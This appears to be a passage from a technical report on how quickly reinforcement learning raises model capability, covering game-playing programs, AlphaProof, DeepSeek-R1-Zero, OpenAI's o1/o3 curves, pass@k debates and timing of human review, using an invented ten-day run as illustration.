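Even so, games with hidden information don't always require long training runs. Ataraxos needed about one five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost and one-thirtieth of its games, yet became much stronger. AI took years to pass human level at Stratego because nobody had a good method, but once a team had one, the training run took a week.

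Long games are a more lasting obstacle. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go, and one training game could take up to two hours. Berner and colleagues at first waited for each game to finish before training on it. By then, thousands of updates had passed, and the old games were often useless or even harmful for training. They switched to sending a short piece of each game for training about once a minute. The program also received points during the game, for example for collecting resources, so that it did not have to learn everything from the final result.

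The number of possible moves matters most at the start of a run, when play is random. Chess has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and Go about 250, while OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions. A random player in a large game may almost never win, and then the final score gives it nothing to learn from. Straka and colleagues had this problem with Generals.io, where a player wins by capturing the opponent's base. They started with the two bases 2 to 6 cells apart and moved them further apart whenever the program could win at least 60% of its games against a random player.

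Another test gave some programs extra points for good positions. These programs led the others by 150 Elo after 24 hours, but by only 90 after 48 hours. The extra points sped up early learning more than they raised the final level of play.

When OpenAI used eight times as many machines to make each batch of games eight times larger, early training went only about 2.5 times as fast. Efficient software can matter as much as extra hardware. Straka and colleagues built a simulator that runs 42.8 million game turns a second on one GPU, compared with 8,800 for the previous one on a 64-thread processor. Real-world work rarely has a simulator like this. Straka and colleagues also halved the time per round by training on only the 25% of moves that differed most from what the network expected. The network learns little from moves it already predicts well, which is much the same reason that developers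 drop maths problems on which every attempt gets the same score.

The OpenAI Five team spent part of the project's ten months adapting the program to new versions of the game and adding features. Engineers altered the program more than twenty times, each time transferring its skill to the new version, a procedure they called surgery. They estimate that restarting training after each change would have extended the project to 40 months.

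Once the design had settled, the team trained a new program from scratch, using about 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, a fifth of the original total. The new program won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues say this run took two months, but the dates they give, 18 May to 12 June 2019, are 25 days apart.

The length of a first run is therefore a poor guide to how long the next will take. If the developer of the invented ten-day run repeated it with an improved recipe and cut computation by the same proportion as OpenAI did, the model would pass the contractors after about 16 hours instead of 3.3 days. A reviewer who relied on the first run's timing would start more than two days after the model had passed them.

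### Language models and theorem provers

In board games, self-play gives a program an opponent of the right strength, and the rules reliably determine who won each match. To train a language model in a similar way, developers need a source of suitable problems and a way to check the answers.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. As in AlphaZero, a network suggests the next step, a search explores the options, and the network learns from the results. A language model, rather than an opponent, supplied the problems by translating about a million maths problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation can be useful, because the system can still try to prove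 or disprove the resulting statement.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of the question and trained on them for two to three days before it found a proof. This extra reinforcement learning, aimed at a single problem, came after the main run, so a human review at the end of the main run would not have examined the weights that solved the problem.

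Other projects have the model write its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one model set and solve small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or working out which input produced it. Running the program checks the answer. For setting a puzzle, the model earns a reward of 1 minus the share of attempts that solve it, or nothing if every attempt fails. A puzzle solved in 2 of 8 attempts earns 0.75, and one that is always solved earns 0. This steers the model towards setting puzzles that are hard but solvable, much as an equally strong chess opponent is hard but possible to beat.

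The gains were much smaller than in board games. A model with 7 billion weights raised its average score on maths and coding tests from about 40% to 50%. By the conversion used earlier, that is about 70 Elo points, less than the invented run gains on its first day. The difference is partly because the model had already learned a great deal in pretraining, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from nothing.

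*SPIRAL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, trained language models by having them play tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and a very simple form of poker against copies of themselves. The models' scores on maths tests rose, although the training contained no maths problems.

The rules of Go score a game as accurately at the end of a run as at the beginning, but self-play has a less reliable training signal where no program can check the answers. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained one copy of a model to write maths questions and another to answer them. The system treated the most common answer as correct for training, and rewarded the question-writer most when about half of the attempts agreed with that answer. Over three rounds, a small model's average maths score rose by about 6.5 points. But as the questions became harder, the share of these majority answers that were right fell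 from 79% to 63% by the third round.

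## Reinforcement learning on reasoning: the published accuracy curves

Reasoning RL is reinforcement learning on a language model that writes out its reasoning and receives a score for the final answer. It has worked best where developers have correct answers to check against. In the best-documented run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from far below the average contestant in a hard maths competition to far above it in just over eight days. Other developers have since published training curves, usually with less detail about training time and hardware.

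### Eight days of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The R1-Zero run began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a large amount of maths and code. Some web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. R1-Zero therefore started with most of the mathematics it would need.

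Simple rules determined the reward. The model received one reward for correct answers and working code, and a format reward of equal weight for putting its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage of training on worked examples because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

DeepSeek used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $202,000. The 10,400 training steps took an average of 69 seconds each. The system generated 8,192 solutions at a time and divided them among 16 steps, so the model generating the solutions was updated about every 18 minutes.

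The $202,000 excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a model with 30 billion weights and the base model, which cost around $6 million in computation according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. DeepSeek-R1, the more readable model that followed, took about 80 more hours on the same GPUs and another $82,000, plus $10,000 to prepare its training data. Before DeepSeek released these figures, Epoch AI had estimated that R1's reasoning RL cost about $1 million. The two runs together cost less than a third of that, so outsiders' estimates of a run's size from its published results can be far off.

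DeepSeek tracked progress with the 2024 AIME, an invitational competition for strong American high-school students. The model's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the average human contestant scored 37.8%. The January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* reports a final score of 71.0% instead. Both versions of the paper report 86.7% when the model answers each problem many times and submits its most common answer.

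In log-odds, the score rose from −1.69 to 1.26, a gain of about 2.9, or roughly 510 Elo points (450 with the preprint's figure). The human average is −0.50, so the model had made about 40% of its total gain when it reached the average contestant's level. At a constant rate, this would have taken 3.3 days. It probably took less time, because the model's answers were shorter early in the run, which made the steps quicker, and because RL usually brings the largest gains early.

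The average AIME contestant is much better at mathematics than the average person but well short of the best students. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) put a score of 13.9 out of 15 among the top 500 students in the United States, and R1-Zero's 77.9% is equivalent to 11.7. In DeepSeek's other comparisons with people, the finished model did better than about 80% of human competitors at Codeforces, a programming contest site. It scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, below the 81.2% of PhD-level experts with access to the web. One run had therefore passed the human baseline in mathematics and programming but not in science.

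Some of the rise came from raising the limit on answer length. DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the limit. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's score and the length of its answers both jumped at that point. Readers of a training curve need to know when engineers made such changes, or they may mistake the resulting jump for a sudden advance in learning.

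### Easy problems level off first

DeepSeek also tracked accuracy on the MATH problems, which have five levels of difficulty, during the run. On levels 1 to 3, accuracy quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On level 4 it rose from about 78% to 95%, and on level 5 from about 55% to 90%.

The level 5 gain is twice the level 4 gain in percentage points, but the two are much closer on the Elo scale, at roughly 350 and 290 points. The easiest level cannot show much, because it has only 43 of the test's 500 problems and the model's 95–97% there means it missed just one or two.

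A reviewer who tested R1-Zero mainly on easy problems would have concluded that the run had levelled off early, even though the model was still improving quickly on hard ones. Whole tests also become less useful as models improve, because the models already solve nearly all the problems. By June 2026, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 was scoring 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

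### OpenAI's curves for o1 and o3

OpenAI had published a training curve for reasoning RL in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek's preprint, when it announced o1. The model scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. A chart in the announcement plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the amount of computation used in training, on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in computation raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points.

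The original chart had no numbers on that axis. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used a later version that shows relative amounts, and read off a rise in accuracy from about 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported another tenfold increase in computation for the next model, o3. From a chart that combines the two models, Ord read a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. In both charts, accuracy rises by an average of 15 to 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

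OpenAI's presenters did not explain what the computation in the o3 chart included. Epoch AI thinks it was almost certainly RL alone. The first o1 version on the chart used one ten-thousandth as much computation as o3 but already scored around 25%, which would be unlikely if that computation were all of its training.

Models from outside OpenAI show a similar curve. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) describes RL on 50,000 maths problems for 54 models from a single family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. Their error fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of computation. The larger models started with better scores and generally improved more for the same computation.

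### What the straight line means in hours

Charts with a logarithmic axis can make slowing progress look steady, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out. Each equal rise in the score needs several times as much computation as the one before. On fixed hardware, computation grows in proportion to time, so a straight line on such a chart becomes

score = a + b · log₁₀(t)

where t is the time since the run began, a is the score at t = 1, and b is the gain for each tenfold increase in time. The speed at any moment is about 0.43 · b/t. A model that has trained for ten days is therefore improving at a tenth of the speed it had after one day.

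Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer produced the whole o1 and o3 curve in a single run of 100 days on the same machines:

| Time since start | Share of total computation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 0.01% | 26% |
| 2.4 hours | 0.1% | 42% |
| 1 day | 1% | 57% |
| 10 days | 10% | 73% |
| 100 days | 100% | 88% |

The model would make half of its gain on the first day. If the average contestant scored 37.8% on this test too, the crossing time would be less than an hour and a half. By the last day, the score would be rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a day.

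No real run can follow the line exactly, because the formula gives an infinitely low score at the very start and eventually one above 100%. Ord therefore assumes that the points are the middle part of an S-shaped curve. The invented ten-day run follows such a curve, gaining 10 points between days 1 and 2, 15 between days 2 and 4, and 11 between days 5 and 10. These gains are similar enough that the curve looks fairly straight on a logarithmic axis, even though it has a ceiling. So we can't tell from a straight line over a limited range how much further the score can rise. Khatri and colleagues fit curves with a ceiling to early results to forecast the rest of a run.

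The slowdown also depends on the developer adding no machines. Developers have quickly added computation between runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released o3, with its tenfold increase in computation, four months after o1.

### Muse Spark and MAI-Thinking-1

Developers were still reporting the same curve shape in 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the model's pass@1 and pass@16 on its training problems both rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Its accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks outside the training set, which matters because a model can improve on its training problems partly by memorising them.

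Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as evidence that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. Researchers disagree about how far pass@k can settle such questions, and the next section covers this disagreement.

The announcement gives the shape of the curves but not the run's length in hours. The time per step probably varied, because Meta penalised long reasoning during training. On AIME, Muse Spark first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then used more again as it improved further.

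Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is more detailed. Microsoft started with a model that had never trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning and ran RL for thousands of steps. Here too, scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of steps. To save computation, engineers first limited answers to about 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the limit until it reached 128,000. To control difficulty, the system made 16 attempts at each problem and dropped it if fewer than 5% or more than 80% succeeded. It then made 128 attempts at each remaining problem and trained only on those it solved between 10% and 80% of the time.

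The published maths curve joins several training runs. Small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that updated the weights sometimes built up until the scores collapsed. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint often failed, because the fault was already in the weights many steps before the scores fell. Engineers instead took about a million of the model's own solutions, trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them, and resumed RL from there. They used the same method to transfer the model's skills to newer base models.

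A restarted run begins above beginner level, and the model may already exceed the human baseline at the first step, with weights that no reviewer has examined. Reviewers could not predict this from the time at which the original run crossed that baseline.

Microsoft also trained separate specialist models in science and maths, in coding and tool use, and in helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on their outputs and finished with a short RL run. This combined model, which Microsoft released, scored 97.0% on AIME and 73.5% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Reviewers who followed only the maths run would have known little about the released model's coding ability.

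The largest RL job used 4,864 Nvidia GB300 chips, with 4,096 generating answers and only 768 updating the weights. The speed of such a run therefore depends largely on how fast the system generates attempts, as it does in training on games.

### Agentic coding runs

In agentic coding, a model works through a software task over many turns, reading files, running commands and editing code. Automatic tests usually provide the reward. One attempt can take hours, so these training runs include far fewer attempts than runs on maths problems.

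In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The run had 108 steps on 64 H200 GPUs. Each step normally used 8 attempts at each of 16 tasks, for about 14,000 episodes, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, rose from 67.4% to 82.0%, or about 140 Elo points. Its score on DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing software, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%, or about 90 Elo points.

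Few episodes may have been enough because the model was already close to succeeding. In its failed attempts at DeepSWE before training, it typically passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. The benchmark gives no credit for partial success, so fixing one missed requirement can turn a failure into a success. The training reward did give partial credit. A solution that met 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25, but it earned nothing if it broke a feature that had worked before. With partial credit, the model can learn from a group of attempts even when none fully succeeds.

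Some of these gains are less certain than the percentages suggest. The 31.0% starting score on DeepSWE came from a public leaderboard. When Mehta and colleagues ran the untrained model themselves, it scored 26.5%, which makes the gain about 130 Elo points instead of 90. On SWE-Marathon, where the model must build complete software systems, the score rose from 5% to 25%, but the test has only 20 tasks, so the model went from solving one to solving five. The three researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and sells data to AI developers.

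Another coding run made most of its gain within 40 steps. *CodeMidas* (2026) reports that the model's pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 35.0% to 44.7% over the run. At every test from step 40 onwards, the pass rate was about 8 to 10 points above its starting level. The model's attempts also grew longer, so part of the improvement came from doing more work on each task.

Scores can fall just as quickly. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) compares a pass/fail reward with a method that grades the attempts at a task as a group and redistributes the credit among them. With the pass/fail reward, the score on DeepSWE fell from 58.5% at step 20 to 50.2% at step 28, and the researchers stopped the run. The model's attempts had been getting longer, and more were hitting the length limit before finishing. With the new method, the score peaked at 63.4%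 at step 44.

| Run | Test | Start | End | Steps | Hours | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% | 10,400 | 198 | 101,000 H800-hours |
| OpenAI o1 and o3 | AIME | about 26% | about 88% | – | – | 10,000-fold increase |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | AIME 2025 | – | 97.0% (released model) | thousands | – | up to 4,864 GB300 chips |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 108 | – | 64 H200 chips |
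| Kimi K2.7 Code | DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | 108 | – | 64 H200 chips |
| *CodeMidas* | Held-out coding tasks | 35.0% | 44.7% | most of the gain by 40 | – | – |
| Coding, pass/fail reward | DeepSWE | 58.5% (step 20) | 50.2% | 28 | – | – |
| Coding, group grading | DeepSWE | – | 63.4% (peak) | 44 | – | – |

Hours are the hardest figure to find. Ord notes that developers often treat the training curves of their newest models as confidential.

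Published results also favour runs that worked. *What Broke & Why* (2026) is a rare account of a failed run, in which a model with 14 billion weights trained on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and did not learn to solve them. A new coding run may well improve more slowly than the published ones, or not at all.

### Ord and Epoch AI on the returns to more computation

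Ord argues that reasoning RL gives poor returns compared with inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer. OpenAI's o1 announcement charted AIME scores against each, over a hundredfold increase in compute. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL. The RL line is about half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 10,000 times as much, compared with 100 times as much inference.

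By this reasoning, multiplying RL computation by R raises scores about as much as multiplying inference by √R. The comparison between o1 and o3 fits this estimate, since o3 had ten times as much RL and matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens (√10 is about 3.2). Ord finds a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5, but this is weaker support because the tenfold increase in RL between them is an assumption.

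Ord also argues that RL helps largely because it teaches models to make good use of longer answers. R1-Zero's jump when DeepSeek doubled its length limit is consistent with this. A checkpoint tested with a tight limit on answer length could score well below what it can do, as AlphaGo Zero did without its search.

Poor returns from RL mattered little while it cost far less than pretraining. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that RL for Grok 4 already cost as much as pretraining. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further increases in RL became too expensive.

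Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied in February. It agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, but adds that RL also makes some new tasks possible. It objects to the 10,000-fold figure mainly because the evidence is thin. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with missing axis numbers, and such slopes often depend on details that only the developer knows. The later version of the o1 chart partly resolves the axis problem by confirming the hundredfold range, but the points are still few and all come from one company and one maths competition.

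Epoch AI also argues that training recipes have probably improved since o1 and o3. It cites a study in which a newer recipe gave more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, although the study used far less computation than OpenAI's runs. A steeper slope could change Ord's conclusion. If the slope doubles, the number of tenfold increases needed halves, so the rise from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much RL instead of 10,000 times.

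The same disagreement affects estimates of how much a model can change during a single run. On fixed hardware, a ten-day run has used 240 times as much computation by the end as it had after its first hour. At Ord's slope of 15 points for each tenfold increase, the score would rise by about 36 points between the first hour and the end. At twice the slope, it would rise by about 71.

As a rough check, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score rose by 62 points in 198 hours. If little of that gain came in the first hour, or about the first 50 steps, the score rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in training time. That is nearly twice Ord's slope, and DeepSeek used GRPO, the older method in Epoch AI's comparison. Part of the rise came from the longer answer limit, and one run isn't enough to settle the question. Still, anyone predicting R1-Zero's progress from the o1 and o3 curves would have expected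 a much slower rise.

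## Whether a fast rise is new ability or ability the model already had

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME rose 62 points during RL. The training may have taught the model new ways to solve problems, or it may have made solutions that the model could already produce occasionally more frequent. In the second case, the score can rise quickly, but it cannot exceed the share of problems that the base model (the model before RL) could sometimes solve. New solutions would raise that limit during the run.

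The base model in the invented ten-day run scores 20% in one attempt. Suppose it solves 85% of the held-out problems at least once in 1,000 attempts. If RL only brings out solutions the model could already find, a longer run could raise its score well past the specialist's 68%, but not to the champion's 90%.

### The pass@k test

To tell the two apart, researchers compare the base model with the trained one at pass@1 and at pass@k for a large k. Suppose training turns a problem that the model solves 1 time in 100 into one it solves 60 times in 100:

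| Attempts (k) | pass@k before | pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 16 | 15% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | almost 100% |

Pass@1 rises sharply but pass@1000 hardly changes, because the base model could already find the solution with enough attempts. If the base model could never solve the problem, pass@1000 would rise from 0% to almost 100%. Small values of k can't distinguish the two cases. Pass@16 rises steeply even in the first case, where the model has learned no new solution, so the rising pass@16 in Meta's chart for Muse Spark fits either explanation.

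Even a large k can miss rare solutions. Cheng and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 1,024 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 0.29%, or 1 in 350. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore treats pass@k as a useful but imperfect proxy for what a base model can do.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite error, making a model seem to have an ability it lacks. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would answer about 64% of the problems correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. On four-option questions, 16 attempts are enough to reach 99%. The test works best on tasks such as coding, where a guess almost never passes, or when someone reads the reasoning behind the rare successes.

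### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the test to maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, a base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Guessing does not seem to explain the base model's successes. The researchers read its successful answers to the hardest problems, and for five of the six problems they could judge, at least one answer had valid reasoning.

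They also tested checkpoints from a single run on competition problems:

| Step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On held-out problems, pass@1 rose by 15 points in the first 150 steps and by only 3 in the next 300, while pass@256 fell. The run slowed down long before it reached the base model's 69%, so that figure would have been far too high as a forecast of the final score and is at most an upper limit. It is still useful for comparing possible starting models, because *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that base models with a higher pass@k generally have a higher pass@k after RL.

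The limit can also be well above human level. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights solved 66% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts, too few for guessing to add much. RL could raise such a model's score far past the average contestant's 37.8% without teaching it anything new.

### Longer training and ProRL

The Nvidia project ProRL (2025) reported that prolonged RL widens the range of problems a model can solve. The project started with a small reasoning model of 1.5 billion weights and penalised it during training for drifting too far from a reference copy. Engineers periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so that the model could keep changing.

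*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, tested ProRL's models with thousands of attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL scored 96% in one attempt and the base model 12%, yet both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. ProRL's first version kept its lead on three other puzzles, including BoxNet, at the largest number of attempts tested. Training therefore seems to have added new ability on a few kinds of puzzle, but the second version lost more than it gained overall.

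### Wider on some tests, narrower on others

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns after a single run. They trained the 14-billion-weight Qwen model on maths for 200 steps and made 1,024 attempts at each test problem:

| Test | pass@1, base to trained | pass@1024, base to trained |
|---|---|---|
| BoxNet | 3.8% to 9.9% | 34% to 51% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% to 33.5% | 90% to 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% to 24.0% | 76.7% to 83.3% |
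| MATH-500 | 73.0% to 87.1% | 97.8% to 96.6% |

The AIME changes at pass@1024 are weak evidence. The drop on AIME 2024 comes from two problems. In 1,024 attempts at each, the base model solved one three times and the other once, and random guessing would produce about one success. The BoxNet gain is larger, and adding coding problems to the training raised pass@1024 further, to 67%.

To compare how the base and trained models solved problems, the researchers collected 16 answers per question from each model on 240 questions. Another language model then grouped the answers by strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding question, all 16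 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search.

The base model may already use a strategy that doesn't appear in a sample of 16 of its answers. If it used the strategy 5% of the time, the strategy would be missing from about 44% of such samples.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed set and then carries it out. RL makes the language model more likely to pick strategies that earn rewards in training, both on the training problems and on new problems that resemble them. These strategies keep their original relative frequencies, while the rest become rare.

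For example, suppose a base model picks strategy A 90% of the time, B 9.9% and C 0.1%, and that training favours B and C. After long training, it picks B 99% of the time and C 1%. On a problem that only C solves, pass@100 rises from 10% to 63%. On a problem that only A solves, the success rate falls from 90% to nearly zero. Both changes happen even though the model's library of strategies stays the same.

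Something like this may have happened on a coding problem that the base model solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the inputs first. After the model was trained on maths and code, every program it wrote for that problem was too slow. On another problem, the model had no successes before training and 74 after.

### Tasks with many steps

RL may widen coverage more when a model acts over many turns. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Within 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model hadn't, and failed on one that the base model had solved. Chance alone would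 produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. On four interactive tests, the trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. But their individual actions were no better on average. In a coding test, the trained model chose the better next action in only 47% of situations, but in 67% of those that followed an error.

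The base model could plausibly have taken any single action the trained model took, but it was much less likely to produce the complete sequences. Small differences multiply over a long task, so a model that is twice as likely to produce each of 20 steps is about a million times as likely to produce all of them in sequence. The base model's pass@k can therefore be close to zero on a long task even when it is capable of every step, and reviewers who treated that score as a limit on what the run could achieve would underestimate the run. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, the trained models' lead shrank and sometimes disappeared.

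### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

RL also changes how much a model writes before it answers. Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with its predecessor. At the same answer length, the reasoning model was only slightly better, and most of its gain came from using about 30 times as many tokens.

A few token choices can set off the longer reasoning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose AIME score rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with RL. They had the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain and nearly doubled the average answer length, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" was enough to recover 35% of the gain. If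 so few choices account for most of a gain, training has little to change, which may help explain why scores can rise so quickly.

In models that already write long answers, RL can raise scores by making them finish within the token limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their base models on maths and physics. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. On problems where the trained models did better with the 4,000-token limit, they scored 68% at that limit and the base models scored 44%. Given 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80% on the same problems.

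When the base models had enough space to finish their answers, the remaining gain came mostly from the trained models more often solving problems the base models could already solve sometimes. Problems that only the trained models could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. Yang initially classed a problem as beyond the base model after just eight failed attempts, but further sampling and reading confirmed only 3.5% of the 144 physics cases checked.

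Evaluators can separate these effects by giving both models the same token limit and recording how many answers each one finishes. Suppose the base model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 30%. The trained model finishes 80% and gets 65% of those right, for a score of 52%. By Yang's method, finishing accounts for 19.5 points of the gain (30% × 65%) and accuracy for 2.5 (50% × 5%). Evaluators can best measure accuracy on problems that both models finish, since the newly finished ones tend to be harder.

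Yang recommends setting the token limit at or above the one used in training. A higher limit does not help when a base model ends its answers before reaching it, so evaluators should also plot scores against the tokens each model used and compare the base and trained models at equal lengths. However, a model's score with long answers is the right measure of what it can do, because users can let it write long answers.

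### Self-play from random weights

AlphaGo Zero had no earlier ability for training to bring out. Its random starting network would not have beaten a professional in any feasible number of games, so a pass@k test would have put the limit of its ability near zero. Search and self-play still took the program past AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours.

Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has far more possible outputs than a Go program has moves, so a language model with random weights would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this, but it also keeps most attempts close to what the model learned in pretraining. With 16 attempts per problem, a solution the model finds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of appearing, so training can rarely reward it.

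Practice on other problems can make such a solution more likely, but the evidence so far suggests that the model first needs some ability to use the required strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers trained a model to solve chains of small algebra problems. After the model had seen worked examples with two parts, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL improved the maths skills it trained, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

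### Telling which kind of rise a curve shows

A pass@1 curve alone cannot show whether a fast rise is new ability or ability the model already had. Reviewers also need to sample the base model and a recent checkpoint many times on the same held-out problems. A thousand attempts at each of 100 problems is 100,000 episodes per model, about 2% of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Reviewers should compare results problem by problem, because models with similar totals can solve different problems. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, each model solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same. A newly solved problem is better evidence of new ability when the model solves it repeatedly and with sound reasoning.

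| Result | Likely source of the rise | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 rises, pass@1000 stays flat or falls | More frequent use of existing solutions | The base model's pass@1000 is a rough upper limit, and the run may slow well before it |
| Both rise, with repeated successes on problems the base model never solved | Solutions that are new or were too rare to find | The old limit no longer holds, so test later checkpoints too |
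| The gap closes when both models get more tokens | Finishing in time | Little more to gain once nearly all answers finish |
| The gap is small at equal answer lengths | Longer reasoning | Further gains may depend on still longer answers |

In the invented run, reviewers could repeat the test on day 5. If the model still solves about 85% of the problems within 1,000 attempts, it probably can't reach the champion's 90% with this recipe. If it now solves 93%, and the new successes hold up when checked, reviewers should no longer rule out its reaching 90%.

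## Predicting the end of a run from its early checkpoints

At the end of day 3 of the invented run, the model scores 48%, just below the contractors' 50%. Reviewers want to know when it will pass the specialist's 68%, and whether it will reach the champion's 90%. Sampling the base model a thousand times per problem gives them a rough upper limit but no dates. They can estimate the dates by fitting a curve to the scores so far and extending it.

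Predicting the end of a run from its early checkpoints is an idea that comes from pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Kaplan and colleagues, who found in 2020 that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and the computation grow. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues used such curves to work out how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. Later researchers extended the method from loss to test scores. Khatri and colleagues reported that RL had no comparable method when they published theirs in October 2025.

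### From test scores to a forecast

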